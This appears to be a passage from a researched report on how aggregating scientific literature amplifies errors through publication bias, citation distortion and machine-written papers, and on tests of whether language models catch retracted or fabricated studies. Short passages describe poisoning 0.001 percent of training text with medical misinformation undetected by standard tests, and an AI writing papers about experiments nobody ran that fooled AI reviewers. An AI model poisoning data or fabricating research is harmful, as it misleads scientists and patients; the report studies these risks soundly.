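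Formulaic papers also weaken one of the better signs of reliability, the independence of the teams reporting a claim. If five teams publish the same association from NHANES, they may share no authors or institutions, and would then get a perfect score on Danchev and colleagues' measure of social independence. But they have all analyzed the same survey, often with answers from the same people, so any chance pattern in that sample will appear in all five papers. Software that measures independence by the names on a paper would also need to check the source of the data.

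## How can combining many papers make an unreliable claim look stronger?

Ten papers are good evidence for a claim if they report ten separate tests. They are much weaker evidence if they all analyze the same experiment, or if fifty other tests did not support the claim and were never published. A person or program that only counts papers will rate the claim as equally strong in all these cases, even if every paper reports its results honestly and the software reads each one correctly.

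### Four positive papers

Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being true before anyone tests it, and a study comes out positive 60% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false. A positive result is therefore three times as likely if the claim is true, which means the result has a *likelihood ratio* of 3.

The calculation is easiest with odds, the chance that the claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. Bayes's rule gives the new odds after a result:

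$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\text{likelihood ratio}$$

Each independent positive result triples the odds:

| Positive papers | Odds | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| 2 | 9 to 9 | 50% |
| 3 | 27 to 9 | 75% |
| 4 | 81 to 9 | 90% |

Counting cases gives the same answer. Among 10,000 such claims, 1,000 are true, and about 130 of these get positive results in four studies in a row (1,000 × 0.6⁴). About 14 of the 9,000 false claims do too (9,000 × 0.2⁴). So about 130 of the 144 claims with four positive papers, or 90%, are true.

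Now suppose the four papers all analyze one dataset in the same way. If the first paper is positive, the other three will be positive too, whether or not the claim is true. Those three have a likelihood ratio of 1, so they leave the odds at 3 to 9. The four papers together justify only 25% confidence in the claim.

Unpublished results can do far more damage. Suppose twenty groups tested the claim independently, four got positive results and published them, and the other sixteen found nothing and put the work aside. A null result occurs 40% of the time if the claim is true and 80% of the time if it is false, so its likelihood ratio is 0.5, and each one halves the odds. The full record gives:

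$$\frac{1}{9}\times 3^4\times\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{16}=\frac{81}{9\times 65{,}536}\approx\frac{1}{7{,}282}$$

Given all twenty studies, the claim has about a 0.01% chance of being true, but someone who has seen only the four positive papers still puts it at 90%. Four positive results is the average for twenty studies of a false claim (20 × 0.2), whereas the average for a true claim is twelve.

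Fewer than sixteen missing results can still mislead a reader. If four are missing, the correct figure is 36% instead of 90%, and if seven are missing, it is below the 10% at which the claim started.

### When null results stay unpublished

Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016), in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, modeled how this problem affects what a scientific community accepts as fact. In the model, scientists test one claim repeatedly and publish every positive result but only a fraction of the null results. Readers update their belief by Bayes's rule after each paper, as in the example above, until they are sure enough to accept the claim as fact or reject it. They know how often studies go wrong, but they don't correct for the missing null results.

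One of the model's illustrations uses the same numbers as the worked example and assumes that a tenth of null results get published. Out of 100 studies of a false claim, 20 are positive and 80 are null. Readers see the 20 positive results and eight of the null ones, so 71% of the published papers support the false claim.

Each positive paper triples a reader's odds that the claim is true, and each null paper halves them. It takes about 32 null papers to cancel the 20 positive ones, so at least 32 of the 80 null results, or 40%, have to be published. If fewer are, the average new paper on a false claim makes readers believe it more.

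The general threshold follows from the model's formula for the average change in belief. If $\alpha$ is the chance that a study of a false claim comes out positive, $\beta$ is the chance that a study of a true claim comes out null, and $\rho$ is the rate at which null results get published relative to positive ones, research tends to correct a false claim only if

$$\rho>\frac{\alpha\,\ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}}{(1-\alpha)\,\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\beta}}$$

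Suppose readers accept a claim when they are 99.9% sure it is true and reject it when they are 99.9% sure it is false. If all results are published, readers accept the false claim in the example at most about one time in 9,000. If only a tenth of the null results are published, they accept it more than 99.9% of the time.

Demanding more evidence before accepting a claim doesn't solve the problem. Below the threshold, further papers push belief in the wrong direction on average, so under a stricter standard the community just reads a larger number of misleading papers before it accepts the claim. Nissen and colleagues found that, for some settings of the model, stricter standards made false claims more likely to be accepted.

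More accurate experiments, with the conventional 5% chance of a false positive and a 20% chance of a false negative, lower the threshold from 40% to about 9%. But if scientists try several analyses and report the one that worked, the actual false positive rate may be 25% while readers still assume 5%. The threshold then rises to about 59%.

Researchers can rarely count the trials missing from journals, but they could for antidepressants because companies had registered the trials with the US Food and Drug Administration. In a 2008 analysis by Erick Turner and colleagues, 37 of 38 positive trials appeared in journals as positive. Of 24 negative trials, three appeared as negative and another five appeared as positive after their authors recast the results. If those rates applied to 100 trials of a drug that did nothing, with the usual 5% of false positives, journals would contain about 25 positive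 reports and 12 negative ones.

In the model, true claims are nearly always accepted, because publication bias favors positive results. Null results may become easier to publish once a claim is popular, because they are then surprising. When Nissen and colleagues added this effect, false claims succeeded much less often. They also point out that some effects can go in either direction. If gene A has no influence on gene B, false positives should include both increases and decreases, and a careful reviewer would notice the disagreement. But claims extracted by software may lose this protection. Nearly all of Literome's were positive, so there was little disagreement to notice.

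The model treats each claim in isolation and gives every study the same error rates, so it can't be used to estimate how many accepted facts are false. The threshold is its most useful result because it shows that true and false claims can become harder to tell apart as a literature grows.

### Chains of uncertain links

Systems for literature-based discovery also join claims, as Swanson did when he inferred a link from A to C through B. Suppose each published link has a 65% chance of being right and errors are independent. The chance that both links are right is 0.65 × 0.65, or about 42%. For three links, the chance is about 27%. Even if a link is wrong, the conclusion may still be true by luck.

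If two links in a chain tend to be wrong together, perhaps because both experiments used the same mislabeled cells, fewer chains contain an error. If they are always wrong together, both are right 65% of the time. But when two papers support the same claim, a shared error makes the second paper less useful as a check on the first.

The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen described a more general version of the problem in *(Some) garbage in, gold out* (2011), a response to a question about whether scientific knowledge changes when large networks of people produce it. One of his examples was the search for the Higgs boson at the Large Hadron Collider, which analyzed about 600 million particle collisions a second with tens of millions of lines of code. No one person could check the whole chain of evidence, and the code certainly contained bugs.

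Nielsen argued that a conclusion that depends on a few hundred steps is fairly safe if one step in 100,000 is wrong. He wrote that with a million or a billion steps, even one error per million becomes "a guarantee of failure" unless the system can tolerate errors. That overstates the risk for a million steps, which would still have about a 37% chance of containing no errors. For a billion steps, that chance is effectively zero.

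Nielsen proposed borrowing from safety engineering to develop methods of "fault-tolerant discovery", though he did not have a worked-out design. A Boeing 747 has six million parts, and its designers assume that some will fail and limit the damage when they do. Software that combines published claims needs such methods much more than an aircraft does, because far more than one in a million of those claims are wrong.

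A system could require several routes to the same conclusion. If three separate two-link routes connect A to C, and each link is right 65% of the time, at least one route has both links right 81% of the time. But if all three begin with the same claim about A, that figure drops to 62%, because an error in that claim breaks every route. Graph diffusion, the method behind Watson's rankings, adds up many routes through a network but doesn't check whether they depend on the same papers.

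### How citations built a belief

Real literatures also contain chains of citations, in which one paper supports a statement by citing another. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009), a neurologist at Harvard Medical School, traced every such chain for one medical claim. The claim was that in patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, muscle fibers produce β amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, and are damaged by it.

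He found 242 papers that discussed the claim, connected by 675 citations. Very few of the papers contained relevant measurements. Only four of the ten most influential papers in the network did, and all four came from one laboratory. Two of those four probably reported mostly the same data without citing each other.

Six other papers had data that weakened or contradicted the claim. Three of these, from independent laboratories, covered 35 patients. Of those patients, 28 had no affected muscle fibers and the other seven had five or fewer, out of the thousands in a typical sample. Yet 94% of citations to the original data went to the four supportive papers and 6% to the six critical ones. Nobody published a rebuttal of the critical results, and most authors ignored them.

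Greenberg described several ways in which the claim gained support without new data:

- **Amplification.** Authors cited review articles and animal experiments that had no data on whether patients' muscles contain the protein. Four reviews by one research group lay on 95% of all the citation paths.
- **Diversion.** One study found no β amyloid or its precursor in three of five patients and found them in only a "few fibers" in the other two. Three later papers cited it as confirmation.
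- **Transmutation.** A suggestion that β amyloid "may represent early changes" in the disease became a flat statement, in a later paper, that it appears first. The later paper cited the suggestion as its evidence.

Supportive citations grew sevenfold between 1996 and 2007, while the number of supportive citation paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. A path is any sequence of citations leading from one paper to another, so paths multiply rapidly in any growing literature, even one about a true claim. The growth in paths is therefore weaker evidence of bias than the uneven treatment of the ten papers with data.

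Greenberg studied belief in the claim and did not test whether it was true. He also chose the example, so his study can't show how common the pattern is. But a second medical literature looks similar. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a citation network built from 51 follow-up studies of surgery to remove tumors that have spread to the lungs. The studies cited each other heavily, but only two cited an article that questioned whether the operation works.

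The pattern also occurs outside medicine. In *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025) collected more than 3,600 documents to trace the claims that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and takes 70% of the fresh water that people withdraw. Between 60% and 80% of the citation paths ended in a document that had no supporting data or did not contain the number. Only about 1.5% of the documents cited as support provided original data.

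Both numbers had weak citations, but the water figure is more plausible than the crop figure. When Puy and colleagues recalculated them from available data and models, 80% of their estimates for irrigated wheat and maize were below 40%. Their estimates for water ranged from 45% to 90%, so 70% is possible but much less certain than its constant repetition suggests. They also found that citations made an uncertain statement definite in about 9% of paths and did the reverse in about 8%. Citations therefore removed caution about as often as they added it, unlike the early changes in Greenberg's example.

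Machine reading could help with such literatures, because a program that searched all 242 myositis papers would find the six critical studies that most specialists did not cite. But a program that counted statements would find overwhelming support for the claim, and one that followed reference lists, as PaperQA2 can, would mostly end up at the four supportive papers. To weigh the evidence properly, the software would have to separate papers that report measurements from papers that repeat them, and detect that four of the studies came from one laboratory.

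### Machine-written papers in the next corpus

Language models can now add to the scientific literature as well as read it, so a system may count another model's output as new evidence. For example, a model might read a paper and write a review that repeats its claim. If someone publishes the review, the next system may find both documents, or train on them, and treat them as two sources. In the worked example, one positive paper justifies 25% confidence in the claim. If three machine-written papers repeat the claim and a system counts them as new tests, its confidence rises to 90%, although nobody has run another experiment.

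In *Dead Science Walking*, Chauhan (2026) calls this "replication laundering" and tries to measure the wider problem with the *null result gap*, which is the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful minus the share that are true. For psychology, Chauhan puts these shares at 92% and 36%, a gap of 0.56. The 36% comes from a project that repeated 100 psychology studies, so Chauhan counts every failed replication as a false hypothesis.

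Chauhan then assumes that an AI system multiplies the bias by 1.4 when it searches for papers, by 1.3 when it writes a summary, and by 1.2 when another model judges the result. The product is 2.18, so Chauhan concludes that a standard system can roughly double the distortion.

Nobody measured these three numbers in a working system. Chauhan bases them on research that is only loosely connected to them. The 1.4 is based partly on evidence that strong results are more likely to be published, which the null result gap already includes. The 1.3 is based on Peters and Chin-Yee's finding that models broaden conclusions, which is different from favoring positive results. The 1.2 is based on evidence that models acting as judges prefer longer answers or whichever answer comes first. Those preferences help a false positive claim only if it is longer or comes first.

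The definition also requires each factor to be at least 1, so Chauhan's index can't show when a search tool reduces the bias, as one that deliberately looked for failed replications could. The paper computes the index in two ways. By its definition, the index is the product of the three factors, 2.18, but a few lines later Chauhan multiplies that by the gap of 0.56 and gives the index as 1.22. A gap between two probabilities can't exceed 1, and Chauhan explains the 1.22 as a sign of saturation. Chauhan describes the factors as rough estimates and calls for experiments to measure them. Until those are done, 2.18 illustrates how biases could compound but doesn't measure how much they do.

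There is better evidence that unchecked machine output is entering the literature. Language models sometimes invent references, and these should rarely appear in careful work, so their presence suggests that machine output went unchecked. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Some references fail to match a database because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the researchers measured how much the unmatched rate had risen since before language models became common. They estimated that the four collections they studied would gain about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

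In August 2025, these references made up a small share of the total, from 0.21% on the biology preprint server bioRxiv to 1.91% on a social science server. They were spread thinly across many papers rather than concentrated in a few obvious fakes. Computer science conferences had similar problems. According to *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026), an investigation of 300 submissions to a major machine-learning conference found at least one AI hallucination in 60 of them.

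Zhao and colleagues examined the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and estimated that 85.3% of the invented references had survived later checks. They also found a growing number of references to nonexistent works that other papers already cite. They may have missed the most widely cited of these works, because their method accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it consistently.

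A sentence that cites an invented reference may still be true, and may have a real source that the author failed to find. The audit shows that some authors publish machine output without checking it and that the errors can spread. Zhao and colleagues warn that future models will train on these papers, but they did not measure whether such training has made any model less accurate.

According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg and her team made up an eye condition called bixonimania. In early 2024 they described it in two blog posts and two preprints, one of which stated that the whole paper was made up. By April, chatbots from Microsoft and Google were describing the condition as real. Some scientists also cited the preprints. *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease* reports that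 one of the papers citing them appeared in the peer-reviewed journal Cureus, which later retracted it.

This case shows a false claim passing from preprints into both chatbots and a journal. It doesn't show a complete loop, because people planted the claim and the scientists may have found the preprints without a chatbot. There also seems to be no documented case of a false experimental finding gaining wide acceptance mainly because machines kept repeating it.

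In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues simulated part of the loop. They gave language models random sets of 30 papers, drawn from 120 real papers on one machine-learning technique, and asked them to write short articles citing no more than ten. The researchers showed the models real titles and abstracts, but with false author names and dates and no citation counts. They added 120 machine-written articles to the pool in each later round.

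By the last round, the real papers made up about 8% of the pool and received about 16% of the citations. The models still cited them at nearly twice the rate expected from their share of the pool, but more than four in five citations went to machine-written articles. The researchers added all of the machine-written articles to the pool, whereas in practice journals and search engines would filter some out.

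The test also measured how independent the models are of one another. In the opening round, the twelve most popular papers received between 23% and 30% of each model's citations, compared with about 16% for random choices. Eleven models from three companies had very similar favorites. Even the best mixture of models removed less than half of the excess concentration. Eight human experts who worked on some of the same sets showed no comparable shared preference, although one of them did most of the work.

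The experiment examined which papers the models chose and did not test whether those papers were right. But the result matters to anyone who asks several AI systems to review a question and treats their agreement as confirmation. If four systems choose the same papers, their reviews are more like four analyses of one dataset than four separate tests.

The effect of training models on their own output depends on what else is in the training data. In a 2024 Nature paper, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that models trained repeatedly on machine-generated data gradually lose the rarer parts of the original data. Null results and unusual findings could disappear as a result. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in the same year that models avoided this problem if the generated data were added to the original data instead of replacing them. Keeping the original papers helps preserve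 the information in them, but it doesn't help a model identify which new papers report a real experiment.

### When more papers correct the error

The numbers from the worked example can also support the opposite conclusion. Suppose twenty groups test the claim independently and publish everything. If the claim is true, about 12 studies come out positive and 8 come out null. The odds become:

$$\frac{1}{9}\times 3^{12}\times\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{8}\approx 231$$

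That is a 99.6% chance that the claim is true. If it is false, the expected result is four positive studies and sixteen null ones, which gives the 0.01% calculated earlier. Each study alone is weak evidence, but the twenty together distinguish true claims from false ones almost perfectly. So a system that reads a large literature full of errors can still reach reliable conclusions. The L1000 comparisons in the previous section are consistent with this, because claims supported by several separate groups matched the experiments more often.

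Papers may share a dataset, a faulty method or the effects of journals' preference for positive results. Given everything they have in common, combining them corrects errors if the average new paper, as the reader weighs it, still moves belief toward the truth, and makes errors worse if it moves belief away from the truth.

If a dataset happens to give a false positive, four papers analyzing it will repeat the same error and make the claim look better supported than it is. A literature with too few null results can also make a false claim look well supported, even if the experiments are independent. Random misreadings usually don't produce agreement on a false claim, but consistent ones, such as the mix-up over "ER", can.

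Many groups of papers share only some of their errors. If the errors in $n$ papers have an average correlation of $r$, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, and the papers are equally precise, then their average is only as precise as that of this many independent papers:

$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

With a correlation of 0.25, a hundred papers provide about as much evidence as 3.9 independent ones, and adding more papers can never bring the total above 4. A system that ignores the correlation will become far too confident, even if its conclusion is correct.

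A reader can sometimes make biased papers useful by weighing them differently. Suppose again that only a tenth of null results get published. For a true claim, 100 studies produce 60 positive papers and four null ones, so 94% of the published papers are positive. For a false claim, 71% are. A published positive paper therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.94/0.71, or about 1.3, instead of 3. Four positive papers raise the chance that the claim is true from 10% to 25%. A published null paper has a likelihood ratio of about 0.22, not the 0.5 that a reader unaware of the bias would use, so it is much stronger evidence against the claim than that reader would think.

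With these corrected weights, the average new paper moves belief in the right direction again, and readers of a large enough literature would reach the right conclusion despite the missing results. But the reader has to know roughly how many null results are missing, which Nissen and colleagues think scientists usually can't estimate accurately. Trial registries make an estimate possible in some areas of medicine, because they list studies before anyone knows the results. Most laboratory experiments on genes and proteins have no such list, so a program that reads only published papers has little basis for choosing the weights.

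## Do current systems notice retracted, fabricated or weak studies?

Language models that answer from memory seldom recognize withdrawn papers. In tests from 2025, tools that search the literature did better but still presented many withdrawn papers without a warning. Models also often accept invented medical details. Two leading models of 2026 gave poorly calibrated probabilities for biological hypotheses, even when given relevant experiments. Failure to identify withdrawn papers is the easiest of these problems to fix, because public lists of them exist.

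### Asking a model about withdrawn papers

A *retraction* is a journal's formal withdrawal of a published paper. Journals retract papers for fraud, honest mistakes, plagiarism and publishing the same work twice. The last two don't necessarily make the findings wrong.

Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, collected 217 papers that journals had retracted or that had attracted serious concerns. They chose the papers with the most attention in the news, on Wikipedia and on social media, so that a model would have had a good chance to learn about the problems. In September 2024 they gave each title and abstract to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, without web search. They asked it 30 times per paper to rate the paper's quality on the scale that British universities use for research assessment. None of the model's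 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction, a correction or a relevant error. Most of the papers (73%) had an average score between "internationally excellent" and "world leading".

Thelwall explains in Khedkar's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles* that the request did not mention retraction because "that's not what a user would do". Some of the high scores may have been fair, since journals had corrected about a dozen of the papers and replaced 26 others with new versions.

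The test mistakenly included two more papers with a retraction notice in place of the abstract. The model gave them average scores of 1.01 and 1.13 out of 4. These low scores are consistent with the model being able to use a retraction notice when its input includes one, but they prove little because a notice contains no research to rate.

The team then took 61 claims from retracted papers and asked the same model ten times whether each was true. About two-thirds of the answers called the claim true, partly true or consistent with research, and 1% called it false. Its answers supported the claim that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known cheetah, although that species was described from a single forged fossil and the journal retracted the paper in 2012. Its answers consistently cast doubt on only five claims, all about health and three of them about COVID-19.

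The two-thirds figure is hard to interpret. A retracted claim can still be true, and the team did not test the model on claims from sound papers for comparison. A model that agrees with most plausible scientific statements would produce the same result without favoring retracted work.

GPT-4o mini might have had information about the retractions without mentioning it. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, therefore asked models directly whether papers had been retracted. He ran three publicly downloadable models offline: GPT OSS 120B from OpenAI, Gemma 3 27B from Google and DeepSeek R1 70B. The test covered 161 papers from the earlier set, all retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. The models identified 29, 25 and 19 of them as retracted, or 12% to 18%.

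The three models mostly recognized the same retracted papers. All three identified 14 of them, whereas unrelated guesses would have overlapped on fewer than one. So the models had learned about some retractions, but too few to be useful.

Thelwall also asked the models about 34,070 papers that had not been retracted, again giving only titles and abstracts. Of about 49,000 usable answers, 28 wrongly reported a retraction. With the three models pooled, a "yes" was about 260 times as likely for a retracted paper as for an intact one (15% against 0.06%). That ratio would be lower for obscure papers, because the 161 retracted papers were famous. A "no" was 0.85 times as likely for a retracted paper as for an intact one, so it is almost no evidence that a paper is intact.

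Even when a model correctly said that a paper had been retracted, its explanation was usually wrong. For one mathematics paper that had not been retracted, a model wrote a complete retraction notice that named a journal and accused the researchers of copying text, equations and figures. Thelwall concludes that users can ignore a model's claim that a paper was retracted, but the ratio above seems a good reason to look the paper up.

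Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 references and asked which were retracted, as a careful scientist might. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes the test. Fifty of the references were retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German anesthesiologist who tops the site's ranking of researchers by number of retractions. Another 50 were unretracted papers by Boldt, and the rest were by other people named J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Joachim Boldt's unretracted papers but only about 4.5% of the other people's, which suggests that they relied partly on his reputation.

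Metze's team retested seven of the chatbots three months later and got different answers. Some were now hedged, describing a paper as "worth double-checking". The chatbots included ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini, but Retraction Watch does not report which versions were tested or whether they searched the web, so it is unclear whether their mistakes came from poor memory or poor searching.

### Tools that search for papers

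Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, so the offline results are weak evidence about them. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues came closer to ordinary use in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, which tested the free versions of nine tools between June and September 2025. Four of the tools, Consensus, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Perplexity, search for sources by design, and the first three are made for research. Labenbacher and colleagues describe ChatGPT 5 and Claude as having broader ways of retrieving information, but do not report which answers involved a live search.

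They used the ten most-cited retracted papers and five that journals had retracted shortly before May 23, 2025. For each paper, they asked for an overview of its topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, then asked whether a journal had retracted it and why. They asked every question twice.

| Tool | Papers with all five answers right (of 15) | Papers in an overview or list without a warning (of 15) | Ratings that changed on repetition (of 75) |
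|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 17 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 19 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 7 |

Fifteen papers are too few to rank tools with similar scores. The second column also overstates how well tools that find little do, because a tool passes if it never mentions the retracted paper. But the three research tools got no complete set right in 45 attempts, while the six general ones got 36 right in 90, and that gap is too large to be chance. Labenbacher and colleagues suspect that the research tools rely on databases that are rarely updated.

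The 15 papers include the 1998 article that linked the measles vaccine to autism, an early report that hydroxychloroquine helps with COVID-19, and a large trial of the Mediterranean diet. The New England Journal of Medicine retracted the trial's paper in 2018 and republished it the same day with a corrected analysis and a similar result. A tool that reports the trial's finding without a warning fails the test but does not badly mislead readers about diet.

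Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) had somewhat better results in *AI misuse of retracted literature*. They took 93 retracted papers on stem cells and asked ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 3 which study had reached each paper's conclusion. The retracted paper was the right answer, so the useful measure is how often a model added a warning. According to the paper's table, ChatGPT used retracted papers in 74 answers and noted the retraction in 46. Grok used them in 69 and noted it in 32, although the text gives the first figure as 53 in one place. DeepSeek used one retracted paper, without a warning, and invented references in 82 answers. None of the models called any of 20 unretracted papers retracted.

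ChatGPT gave warnings in about half of its 93 answers, a large improvement on none in 6,510. Yao and colleagues do not report whether the models searched the web, but ChatGPT supplied links in part of the control test, so it probably did. They also found the papers by searching titles for "retracted" or "retraction", so any model that retrieved a paper's record would also have retrieved that word.

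In June 2025, MIT Technology Review reporters asked four research tools about 21 retracted papers on medical imaging (*AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers*, 2025). Consensus cited 18 of the papers, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, all without mentioning a retraction. Consensus then added retraction data from publishers, data aggregators, its own web crawling and Retraction Watch. When the reporters repeated the test in August, it cited five.

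The second test used the same papers, so the company may have known what to fix. Even so, a fall from 18 to 5 within about two months suggests that search tools fail mainly because they lack the data.

There seems to be no large test of this kind on the products of late 2026, but the problem persists. McIntosh and Agrawal (2026), in *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on whether soy labels affect taste. It recommended a paper by the food researcher Brian Wansink as "the most directly relevant" without mentioning that the journal had retracted it in April 2017. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen.

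### How retracted papers get into the training data

A model can repeat a retracted finding because its training data included the finding but not the retraction notice. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, looked for retracted papers in peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training language models. Of 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022, about 12,200 were in the collection. In a checked sample of 145 of these, 79% had no mention of their retraction anywhere in the collection.

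peS2o contains roughly 40 million documents, so retracted papers make up about three in 10,000. That is too few to affect most of what a model learns. On a narrow subject, though, a retracted paper may be one of very few sources, as with the forged cheetah.

Only 7% of the retraction notices for papers matched to the collection cited falsified or fabricated data. The more common reasons were errors or unreliable results (27%), a paper mill or manipulated peer review (22%), duplicated or manipulated images (17%), plagiarism (11%) and duplicate publication (10%). A notice can give several reasons.

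An AI model did nearly all of the reading for the study, and the first check of the matching method failed. Gracia then tested it on 150 new cases and found 145 correct, so the count is probably about right. Gracia co-founded a company that develops the measuring instrument used in the study.

The same study tested whether a label helps. It used European Union law, because the EU publishes formal corrections when a law contains a mistake. In one case, the French version of a directive required employers to keep certain records for at least one year, and the correction changed this to two years. Gracia showed five models the original and corrected versions of 59 passages and asked which one applied. The models ranged from Mistral 7B to Qwen3 235B and had no access to other documents.

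Without labels, the models chose the corrected version 53% of the time, close to the rate expected by chance. The four larger models mostly picked whichever passage came second. When Gracia added a date to each passage and labeled it as the original text or the correction, the models chose correctly 93% of the time. The four larger ones were right in at least 99% of cases, but Mistral 7B was right in only 65%.

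The labeled version was an easy test because the label nearly states the answer, and a correction to a law is simpler than a dispute about an experiment. But a false result can read as plausibly as a true one, just as a rule that employers keep records for one year reads as plausibly as a rule that they keep them for two. A model needs information from outside the passage to tell them apart, and most of these models used it when they had it.

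The labels were in the prompt, so the test does not show what labels in the training data would do. Gracia also could not show that the models' errors came from these collections. A model trained on a legal collection full of uncorrected passages preferred the wrong versions no more often than the general model it was built from.

### Invented conditions and false medical text

Chatbots have repeated claims from fake preprints about bixonimania, an invented eye disease. In a controlled experiment published in Communications Medicine in 2025, Mahmud Omar, Eyal Klang and colleagues wrote 300 short patient descriptions, each with one made-up laboratory test, physical sign or disease. They gave these to six language models and counted how often each model discussed the invention as though it were real. Under ordinary conditions, the rate ranged from 50% to 82% across the models. Adding an instruction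 to be careful cut the average from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%.

The false detail came from the user, so a model may have taken it as given instead of judging it. A larger study by the same group, published in The Lancet Digital Health in 2026, varied the kind of text that contained the falsehood. The 20 models tested accepted false medical statements about a third of the time. The rate was nearly half for statements in a realistic hospital discharge note and about 9% for those in a Reddit discussion. Formal medical writing apparently made a falsehood more convincing. If the same is true of journal articles, models would be more likely to accept a fabricated study when it looks like a real one.

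Falsehoods can also enter through training. Daniel Alber, Eric Oermann and colleagues reported in Nature Medicine in 2025 that replacing as little as 0.001 percent of the training text with medical misinformation made small models produce more harmful statements. The usual medical tests would not have caught the problem, because the damaged models scored as well as clean ones. Retracted papers make up more than 0.001 percent of peS2o, but they are spread over thousands of subjects, while the planted text concentrated on a few.

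These experiments involve false statements, which a model can sometimes check against what it knows. A fabricated study with a plausible claim is harder to detect. For the 2025 paper *BadScientist*, Fengqing Jiang and colleagues had an AI system write papers describing experiments that nobody had run, then submitted them to AI reviewers. Many of the papers received scores high enough for acceptance, even from some reviewers that had pointed out signs of fabrication. The safeguards the team tried helped little.

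Human reviewers would have trouble too, since they usually see only the manuscript, and a careful forger can make the numbers in a paper agree with each other. Catching that kind of fraud takes the original data, laboratory records or a repeat of the experiment.

### Judging weak evidence

Most weak studies never receive a notice and contain no invented data, so a reader has to examine their methods to recognize them. Thelwall gave the same three offline models full articles from eight journals and asked whether each article's methods had "clear errors". In every journal, Gemma 3 reported such errors in at least 97% of the articles it answered about. Across the journals, the rate ranged from 58% to 95% for GPT OSS and from 58% to 86% for DeepSeek R1.

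Thelwall checked some of the reported errors by hand. Some of the reports were wrong and others were trivial, such as a missing decimal point. In the 30 articles checked, Thelwall found two plausible criticisms, both too complex to be sure about. The models' answers depended much more on the model than on the journal. Users can't pick out the bad papers if a model finds fault with nearly all of them, although asking for errors probably made the models more likely to report them.

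In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) studied how far an experimental result should change a model's belief, a narrower question whose answers they could check. They work at Edison Scientific, a company that builds AI systems for research, and two of them helped lead the Robin project. Their benchmark, EDB-Bio, has 96,000 training cases and 6,000 test cases from three kinds of biological data: the effects of drugs on genes in cancer cells, the genes that cancer cells need to survive, and genetic variants associated with human traits.

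A typical hypothesis is that a certain drug raises the activity of a certain gene in a certain line of cancer cells. The model receives up to 16 results from related experiments, such as the same drug in other cells or similar drugs in the same cells, and estimates the probability that the hypothesis is true. The correct answer comes from the experiment that tested the hypothesis directly, which the model is never shown.

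Two leading models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, ranked the hypotheses well above chance, with AUCs of 0.75 and 0.74. Their probabilities were much less useful. Igoe and colleagues scored these with the *Brier score*, the average squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome:

$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-\theta_i)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of hypotheses, $p_i$ is the stated probability for hypothesis $i$, and $\theta_i$ is 1 if that hypothesis was true and 0 if it was false. Lower scores are better. Half of the hypotheses were true, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. Neither model did significantly better than that.

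A model can rank hypotheses perfectly and still get a poor Brier score. If it gives every true hypothesis a 25% chance and every false one 5%, its score is 0.28, worse than always answering 50%. The leading models' probabilities were also too low, though less severely.

The test is partly responsible. Igoe and colleagues selected cases so that true and false hypotheses were equally common, which they were not in the original data. If most drugs do not affect most genes, a low starting probability is sensible outside the benchmark. Telling the models to start from 50% modestly improved their calibration but made their rankings worse.

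Another of the team's measures avoids this problem because it uses only the changes in a model's belief. Each new result leads the model to multiply its odds by some factor, which is in effect the likelihood ratio it assigns to that result. Igoe and colleagues compared these factors with how often the hypotheses turned out to be true and summarized the comparison in one number, $\beta$:

$$\text{justified factor}=(\text{factor the model used})^{\beta}$$

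If $\beta$ is 1, a model's changes are the right size on average. All the models in the study had a $\beta$ below 1, so their changes were too large. Qwen3, an open model, had the lowest $\beta$, 0.13, when it had to answer immediately. When it multiplied the odds by ten in response to a result, the result justified multiplying them by only about 1.35. The two leading models scored between 0.13 and the best score, 0.89.

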